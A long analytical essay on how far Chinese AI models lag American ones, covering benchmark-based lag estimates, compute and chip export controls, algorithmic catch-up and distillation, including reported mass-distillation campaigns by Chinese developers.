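The forecast that Chinese models will take 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview rests on less direct evidence. Epoch AI had not scored that model, so scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figure into an estimated score of 161. The 90 percent band for when the Chinese trendline reaches that score runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Separate trendlines for Moonshot and Z.ai reach it in the last days of December 2026, a little under nine months after Anthropic's launch. All these central estimates are longer than Kimi K3's lag, whereas they would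 equal it if the lag were fixed.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a longer history on the Artificial Analysis index, with the lag of each open model that beat all earlier open models. By June 17, 2026, 23 of 324 had done so. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, and the shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The most recent of the 23, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, was 3.4 months behind.

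These figures measure a follower's lag on release days, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next release, so an average over all days, like Epoch AI's, will be longer even if the scores are the same.

### One model, two months behind or eight

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In DeepSeek's own results, it matched models that were about two months old.

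CAISI used a simpler form of item response theory, which gives each individual task a difficulty but no slope. It tested DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields and weighted the fields equally. The table shows the percentage scores on some of the benchmarks.

| Test | Material | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 99 | 96 |
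| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Public | 81 | 74 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | From a public platform | 71 | 32 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Not public | 79 | 46 |
| PortBench (software) | Not public | 78 | 44 |

DeepSeek V4 was close on the older public tests but far behind on the two with non-public material. Tuning the model to public tests could explain some of this difference but probably not all of it, because the hacking test uses challenges from a public platform and also shows a large gap.

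DeepSeek has an interest in the lower estimate. CAISI is not neutral either, since its work is part of a government effort to advance American leadership in AI, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results. CAISI also found that American models tended to lead by roughly eight months throughout the period it covered. In November 2025, it evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, the best Chinese model at the time, and found that it too was behind the leading American models.

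Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag between these two when it tested only hacking skills. On AISI's 70 narrow tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to 10 months. The lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks.

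Kimi K3 also had difficulty with long tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 steps in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 was never able to run arbitrary code on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

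### Why a gap of 3 percent can mean many months

Other reports from 2026 put the two countries almost level. Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, estimated that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. The same article cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found the best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March and called the gap "effectively closed".

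Gaps in percentage points don't convert into months, and they shrink as models approach a test's maximum score. In CAISI's results, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 were 3 percentage points apart on SMT 2025 and 33 points apart on ARC-AGI-2. Yet GPT-5.5's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were roughly four times DeepSeek's on both tests, though rounding makes the SMT figure imprecise. Based on CAISI's overall scores, which avoid this shrinking, GPT-5.5 has more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task.

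Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons have no maximum, but their zero point is arbitrary. If the leader's rating is 1,500 and the follower's is 1,460, the leader is 2.7 percent ahead and should win about 56 percent of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut that lead to 1.6 percent without changing how often the leader should win.

The lag that each of these gaps represents depends on how fast the leader gained those points. A 3-point gap is a three-month lag if the leader was gaining a point a month, and a nine-month lag if it was gaining a point a quarter.

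Estimates given in months can be rough too. In the China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind afterwards. In Epoch AI's data, the lag never exceeded 14 months, so the change was much smaller.

### What else biases a measured lag

Leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or commercial reasons, which hides part of their lead, and Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview by February 24, 2026, six weeks before its launch. Counting from that date would lengthen the blogger scaling01's forecast from 11 months to just over 12. Scaling01 also suspects that American companies spend about a month longer on safety testing. But Chinese companies have unreleased models too, so only the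 difference between the American and Chinese release delays affects the comparison.

Followers that tune their models to public tests look closer to the leader than they are. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. Followers may also train on the leader's outputs, a practice called distillation, which helps most with the abilities those outputs display.

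Missing scores can also make followers look further behind. Epoch AI's data from December 2025 contained no capability score for GLM-4.5 or MiniMax-M1, both from Chinese developers. If such a model was the best in China when it came out, leaving it out lengthens the measured lag. Test conditions also affect the comparison. AISI and CAISI could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so its overall hacking score comes from a single benchmark. They also switched off safeguards on American models to measure the models' full ability, which the public versions don't offer.

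### Convergence on a leaderboard

The clearest evidence of convergence comes from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, studied the ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53 percent, and the gap between the leader and the fiftieth-ranked model fell by 66 percent. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also rose 2.4-fold, so the gaps did not narrow simply because the top companies released more models.

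Raman and colleagues then examined whether developers improve most where they are weakest. They took 12 developers with enough releases and compared their ratings in eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing. For each new model they estimated

improvement = η + γ + β × gap + error

The gap is the distance to the best rival in that category before the release. The term η accounts for each developer's usual improvement in the category, and γ accounts for changes that affected all developers in that category and quarter. The estimate of β was 0.48, so a gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The estimate was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

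Followers may not catch up even if β is positive. They may settle at some distance behind a leader that keeps moving, as in the diffusion models of Nelson and Phelps and of Gan. That distance could differ between developers because η does. The shrinking distances in the ratings are stronger evidence of convergence, but they depend on what voters can notice. Voters may be split between two models that both handle everyday questions well, even if only one can complete a long research task.

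In the study's theory, the pattern arises because a shared leaderboard rewards developers for fixing their weaknesses, and diminishing returns make weak areas easier to improve. But Raman and colleagues say their data do not establish that leaderboards cause convergence, because competition and model development change together. Chance could also create part of the pattern, since a model with an unluckily low rating looks far behind and its successor then appears to improve a lot. Their checks suggest that chance does not explain all of it.

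### A wider gap in the autumn

On October 27, 2026, Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its index. According to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site Huxiu, tests with non-public questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the index, up from 45 percent, and complex agent tasks make up 55 percent.

At the launch in October, the best American model scored 58 and the best Chinese model scored 46. By December 8, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 65, while the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47. The gap had grown from 12 points to 18 in six weeks, and MiniMax-M4 was still 11 points below the best American score from October. American companies held all of the top ten places in December.

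Huxiu also compares the 18 points with a gap of 4 in January, but part of that increase comes from a change in the index's tests. On earlier versions of the index, the best open models were 6 points behind in late April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and 9 points behind in yaroslavvb's June data. Only the increase from 12 to 18 was measured on a single version of the index.

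The new tests also undercut the claims of near parity. The release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had brought the gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence down to 3 percent. But the model scored only 13 percent on version 5's test of independent research, compared with 63 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 28 percent on a test of real software engineering, compared with 46 percent for Claude Opus 5.5.

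Six weeks is a short period, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released new models in it. Chinese developers were also improving quickly. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, from December 2, scored 10 points more than the previous version, but still reached only 42. The gap is measured in points, not months, so it would widen if the leader sped up, even if followers stayed the same number of months behind.

### Which view the record fits

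Up to the summer of 2026, most measures of the lag had fallen or stayed about the same.

| Measure | Earlier lag | Lag in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch index, China (Epoch AI, scaling01) | 14 months at most, 7 on average | 4.4 to 5.3 months (July) |
| Epoch index, open models (Epoch AI) | 3 months on average | 4 months (January to May) |
| Artificial Analysis index, open models (yaroslavvb) | 9.8 months (December 2024) | 3.4 months (June) |
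| Hacking tests, open models (AISI, in Import AI) | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months |
| Five fields, China (CAISI) | about 8 months | about 8 months (May) |

Followers' lag can shrink in months while the gap in capability stays the same. Before reasoning models, the frontier rose about 6 points a year on the Epoch index, so a 14-month lag meant a gap of about 7 points. The frontier later rose about 14 points a year, and at that pace a gap of 8 points is a lag of about seven months. This comparison is rough because it sets the longest lag of one period against a typical gap from another, but it suggests that followers may have sped up along with the leader and stayed about the same distance behind in capability.

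The record up to mid-2026 therefore suggests, at least on broad tests, that followers have stayed roughly the same distance behind rather than fully caught up, though the lag has varied too much to be called fixed. The autumn scores point towards divergence, but they cover only six weeks on one index. Divergence would also be slow to show up in measured lags, since Kimi K3 in July was only passing levels that American models had reached in February and March. The date when a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview will be a better test, and scaling01's trendlines put it between late December 2026 and March 2027.

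The frontier kept advancing even in its slowest stretch, between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models, so none of these measurements comes from a real plateau. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (2026), tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that we can't tell from today's lag how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate the abilities that China develops with its own chips, researchers and data from those that depend on American technology, such as smuggled chips and distilled models. China could be five months behind while relying mostly on its own resources or mostly on American technology.

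## Compute: whose growth slows, and whose does not

Chips are the easiest part of China's dependence on American technology to count. They also affect what would happen if progress at the frontier slowed. A shortage of money in the United States would mainly slow the United States, a shortage of advanced chip factories would slow both countries, and export controls slow only China.

### How much compute each side has

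Researchers usually count compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the arithmetic power of an H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, partly from customs records, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute vary with what they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* included both and estimated a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's supply, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article based its estimate on what Chinese companies need and reached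 nearly the same total, though its author warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

Much of the uncertainty about China's compute comes from smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median of 660,000 would be roughly a third of the country's compute. For rented chips, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only narrow the total to between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper bound is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for the whole country.

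The figures for American developers are better. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five of them were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
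| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

For Chinese developers, the best comparison is spending. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but less than OpenAI. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, puts spending on compute for research and development at $4.1 billion for Anthropic, $0.18 billion for Z.ai and $0.14 billion for MiniMax. But MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) calls Z.ai a minor player next to giants such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent.

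### One large project or dozens of small ones

The first model to reach a new capability comes from a single developer, so a country's best chance of reaching the frontier depends on how much compute one developer can use. China has 2.8 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's 1.74 million, but dozens of Chinese companies share them. If ten companies had equal shares, each would have about a sixth of OpenAI's compute. They would repeat many of each other's experiments, and none would have enough compute for a training run as large as OpenAI's biggest.

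Having the chips in one place also helps, because chips working on the same training run constantly exchange data. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the Chinese company Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months, so a 14-fold gap should mean a lag of about 27 months. This matches Epoch AI's list of record holders, in which the record stood at 80,000 in August 2024, 27 months before the Horinger estimate. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach only 141,000 in early 2028, a level the record passed about three years earlier.

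Gul sees an advantage in China's dispersed industry, because the country would stay near the frontier even if one or two of its companies failed. But this resilience does not give any one company enough chips to lead. The government could change this by pooling compute in a national project, as it does in the *AI 2027* scenario.

### How fast supply grows

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, which means it doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth has slowed since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. The leading developers' spending on compute is growing faster than chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the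 third quarter of 2026.

China makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and weaker ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Those chips would have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million H100-equivalents in Nvidia's 5.9 million chips.

Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that supply the processor with data. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made memory, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output. Huawei's production would barely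 grow in two years, while Nvidia's would roughly quadruple.

Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

### Export controls in late 2026

American policy on chip sales to China has changed repeatedly. According to Tom's Hardware, President Donald Trump banned all exports of AI chips to China in April 2025, allowed some weaker models again in July, and let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 in December. Conditions published in the Federal Register in January 2026 cap shipments of a chip to China at half the number shipped to American customers.

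Chinese companies then sought 3.4 million chips, and by May the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Few seem to have arrived, and for several months Beijing restricted sales more tightly than Washington did. U.S. records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The think tank Brookings reported that Nvidia had sold no H200s in China by mid-May because the Chinese government objected. In July an American official still described exports as "minimal", AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

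These approvals could make China's compute grow much faster. Suppose China began 2026 with 2.8 million H100-equivalents, ChinaTalk's figure. Huawei's production would increase that by about 30 percent during the year. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so if the approved chips were all H200s and all arrived, they would raise the increase to about 60 percent. If all 3.4 million arrived, China's compute would grow 2.5-fold, as fast as worldwide chip sales. These estimates leave out other Chinese chipmakers, smuggling and new rentals.

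The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated how chip exports to China would affect the American advantage in compute produced in 2026. Without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of this compute as China. Unrestricted sales of H200s to China would reduce that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

In May, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent, wherever the chips go. But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign data centre. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their best models this way in Southeast Asia.

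On November 16 the bureau announced a rule requiring licences for chips sent to overseas data centres serving Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also covers sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with pending or ongoing sales have 90 days to get a licence, so the effect will not show in Chinese models for some time. Meanwhile, the bureau's head has been pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

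### Which limits would slow whom

| Limit | Slows first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Leader | It has to pay for ever larger data centres |
| Electricity | Leader | It uses more power, and China has cheap energy |
| Regulation | Leader | American law does not apply to training in China |
| Chip and memory production | Both | Factories cannot expand quickly |
| Export controls | Follower | They apply to chips, memory and chipmaking machines |

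Money may soon limit the growth of compute. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projected that the largest American cloud companies would invest $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, this investment was on track to exceed the companies' operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings. Chinese developers have even less money, since the six leading ones earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. A loss of confidence among investors everywhere would therefore hurt both sides, but a loss of confidence in only the very largest projects would help the follower.

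China's energy advantage is smaller than it looks, because its chips use more electricity for the same work. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, whereas OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 came to about 1.1 kilowatts for each.

A chip shortage would affect both sides, though perhaps not equally. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip because of cost and limited supply, according to Epoch AI. The Institute for Progress points out that H200s made for China compete with Nvidia's newer chips for much of the same memory. If a trade disruption caused the shortage, China would suffer more, because Epoch AI estimates it is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. But if Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, stopped making better chips, Huawei could keep catching up,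 because it depends mainly on China's SMIC.

### Two slowdowns in numbers

The table below uses the lag formula to show how much these distinctions matter. The United States starts with 7.2 times as much compute as China, based on the shares Epoch AI reports for them, 72 and 10 percent. The table assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year in both countries and that, without a slowdown, compute grows 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute then grows 7.5-fold a year, and the initial lag is about 12 months. In a slowdown, compute grows 1.5-fold a year, a figure chosen for illustration. The 1.3-fold growth in the last two rows is what Huawei's 2026 output alone would give China.

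| Case | American compute growth a year | Chinese compute growth a year | Ratio after two years | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.5× | 2.5× | 7.2 | 12 months |
| Leader-only slowdown | 1.5× | 2.5× | 2.6 | 8 months |
| Shared slowdown | 1.5× | 1.5× | 7.2 | 16 months |
| Controls restrict China | 2.5× | 1.3× | 27 | 20 months |
| Leader slows and controls restrict China | 1.5× | 1.3× | 9.6 | 18 months |

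China catches up after 3.9 years if only the leader slows, but its lag grows by four months if both slow. In the last row, the follower loses ground even though the leader slows sharply, because controls hold the follower's growth below the leader's reduced pace. So a plateau in American compute would help China only if China could keep expanding its own compute faster than the United States.

The initial lag of 12 months is longer than most measured lags, which suggests that compute isn't the only factor. The mismatch is larger for individual companies. Anthropic used about 23 times as much compute as Z.ai for research and development in 2025. If Anthropic's compute grows fourfold and its algorithms improve threefold each year, that ratio implies a lag of about 15 months. Yet Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index in June 2026. Efficient methods and copying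 must have made up some of the difference, unless the index greatly understates the gap.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic argues in a May 2026 paper that American policy will determine whether Chinese developers stay this close. In the paper's first scenario, the United States stops most smuggling, closes off overseas data centres, tightens controls on chipmaking machines and prevents Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing.

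In the second scenario, these routes stay open and the government loosens controls on chip sales. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and Chinese developers also use American models to speed up their own research. China may gain an overall advantage by adopting slightly weaker AI more quickly in its economy and armed forces.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China. Under the assumptions of the table above, a ratio of 11 means a lag of 14 months, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lag would require a ratio of about 56. Raising the ratio from 7.2 to 11 adds only two to three months, so most of the increase in the US lead would have to come from stopping Chinese developers from copying. The paper recommends both stricter controls and measures against copying, but many of the measures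 against copying would be hard to enforce, and published research would remain available to everyone.

Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, so it would benefit from these policies, which include a law against what the paper calls "distillation attacks". *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an essay in the ChinAI newsletter, accuses the company of unfounded confidence and an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence. But Epoch AI's figures support Anthropic's central claim about chips, since they also show Huawei far behind Nvidia. The figure of 12 to 24 months has less support, because the paper gives no calculation for it.

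### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Opponents of export controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry sooner. *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026), by the market research firm TrendForce, says that China has responded to restrictions by speeding up its efforts to become self-sufficient. TrendForce expects domestic chips to take nearly 90 percent of China's high-end market in 2026. Restrictions also give Huawei more customers, and the problems they run into help Huawei improve its software. Epoch AI thinks this feedback could eventually make Huawei's chips more competitive than their specifications suggest.

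Chinese chips show early signs of progress. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei chips and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run. But in June 2026 the food delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul.

Anthropic replies that China began spending heavily on chips years before the controls and still cannot make the most advanced ones in quantity. Beijing's resistance to H200 imports gives the critics some support, because it suggests that Chinese officials also expect foreign chips to hold back domestic producers. But TrendForce's 90 percent figure describes who supplies the Chinese market and is little help in judging whether that market has enough chips. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, three million H200s sold to China in 2026 would provide more computing power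 than China could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

Both sides could be right about different periods. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It also doubts that before 2030 China will make its own advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. But under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, up from about 1 million in 2028. That would still be 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia may produce two years earlier, in 2028.

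It would also mean growth of roughly 3.5- to 4.2-fold a year. If Huawei kept growing at that rate while Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, Huawei would catch up in 2031 or 2032. Controls would probably keep China short of chips if American compute levelled off before 2030, but they might matter much less if it levelled off a few years later.

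## Algorithms and data: what followers can copy

Chinese developers have stayed closer to the American leaders than their supply of chips would suggest, so they are probably getting more capability out of each chip. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines three ways a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could do this. The company can invent better algorithms and improve its data faster than the leader, replicate the leader's innovations, or use the leader's models, for example by training on their outputs. Only invention could take a follower past the leader, but copying could bring it close enough to make passing easier.

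The essay's test for each route is whether it helps the follower more than the leader, since equal gains would not narrow the gap.

### Inventing better methods

A shortage of compute can encourage invention. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A small company can also take more risks with untested methods, because its failed training runs cost far less than the leader's.

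But AI developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a leader with more compute can test more ideas. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The leaders' salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power.

OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ideas may not have required so much compute, but it still thinks invention favours the leaders, if it favours anyone.

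### Repeating a breakthrough

Followers have repeated some breakthroughs quickly. In late 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins far more accurately than earlier systems, and the company at first disclosed only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. It was less accurate, scoring 80.3 percent on one measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2 percent. Epoch AI estimates that it used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2.

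After OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, several developers produced their own reasoning models within months. DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute that Epoch AI guesses OpenAI used for o1. Epoch AI also heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the method in about two weeks. These times understate the delay, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Even so, competitors can learn from a successful product that a method works and is worth paying for.

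Epoch AI doubts that replication can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a follower that understands a new method immediately still has to train a model with it, which might take three months, while the leader keeps improving. MiniMax and Z.ai also use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not replaced their own research. Leaders can copy followers as well, especially those that publish their methods and models, and researchers move in both directions.

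### Training on the leader's outputs

Distillation is the route most likely to favour followers, because the leader has already paid to develop the teacher model. DeepSeek, for example, used its R1 model to produce about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on them. The table shows the percentage scores of R1 and its students on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. Size is the number of parameters a model uses for each token.

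| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 14-billion-parameter student came within four points of R1 on MATH but was 12 points behind on GPQA Diamond. The smallest student scored 51 points below R1 on AIME. Epoch AI estimates that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond and hundreds of times or more on MATH, so a single benchmark can greatly misstate the savings.

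The gains from distillation appear smaller on broader sets of tests. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. In an April 2026 memo, the White House official Michael Kratsios warned that distilled models could appear to match the originals on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International.

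Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but does not close it. Suppose effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, so that a tenfold gap is a lag of ten months. If distillation made the follower's compute go four times as far, a figure used only for illustration, the gap would shrink to 2.5-fold and the lag to four months. That is close to several of the lags measured in 2026.

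Taking the three routes together, Epoch AI concluded that a company with a tenth of the leader's compute probably can't compete at the frontier. It did not rule out the possibility, because its evidence was limited and another breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change the result.

### The falling cost of catching up

Estimates of algorithmic progress can measure either frontier progress or catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help the leader reach new levels of capability. It is hard to measure because nobody knows how well the old methods would have done with far more compute. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level that someone has already reached. Researchers can measure it from release dates, test scores and estimates of training compute.

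Estimates for pretraining and for catching up differ widely. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. A December 2025 estimate for catching up, covering models from 2023 to 2025, put the fall at 16- to 60-fold a year.

The December estimate combined Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis index. For a given score, such as 30 points, it used each model that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier one. A line fitted to those models, with compute on a logarithmic scale, gave the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach that score. Repeating this at five-point intervals gave a median yearly fall of 16-fold and a weighted average of 57-fold.

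The results for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. The highest came from the series for 45 points, which began with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute. Algorithms had not improved that much in a week, so Grok 3 was probably inefficient for its time. However, removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, which also used a lot of compute, lowered the average only to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

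A more serious objection is that newer models often reason at greater length when answering, which can raise their scores without adding to training compute. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed the company's Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute, equivalent to a fall of about 46-fold a year. But the newer model generated about 60 million tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one. Each token took far less compute, because the newer model uses about 3 billion parameters at a time rather than 72 billion, so its total compute at run time was probably lower. Even so, the longer reasoning probably accounts for part of its higher score, and the December method attributes the whole improvement to more efficient training.

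In separate work from 2025, Gundlach and colleagues took the extra tokens into account and found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance was falling by a factor of five to ten each year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated that algorithms had improved about threefold a year. These figures are for running models, so they don't directly contradict the higher estimate for training.

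Distillation also raises the December estimate, because the method counts the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher. A follower with access to the teacher does save that compute, but the estimate overstates how quickly a follower without access could catch up. Developers also tune newer models to the benchmarks, which inflates the estimate for all followers.

Ho and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2025 and got a median of about tenfold, but their results ranged from twofold to 400-fold, and they considered them unreliable. The December analysis included a forecast of twentyfold for the following year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 200-fold. Catching up has probably become cheaper by more than threefold a year, but how much more is unclear.

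### Accusations against Chinese developers

American companies say Chinese developers have distilled their models on a huge scale without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, The News reported. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

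In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese developers and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages in the table are calculated from those totals.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
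| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

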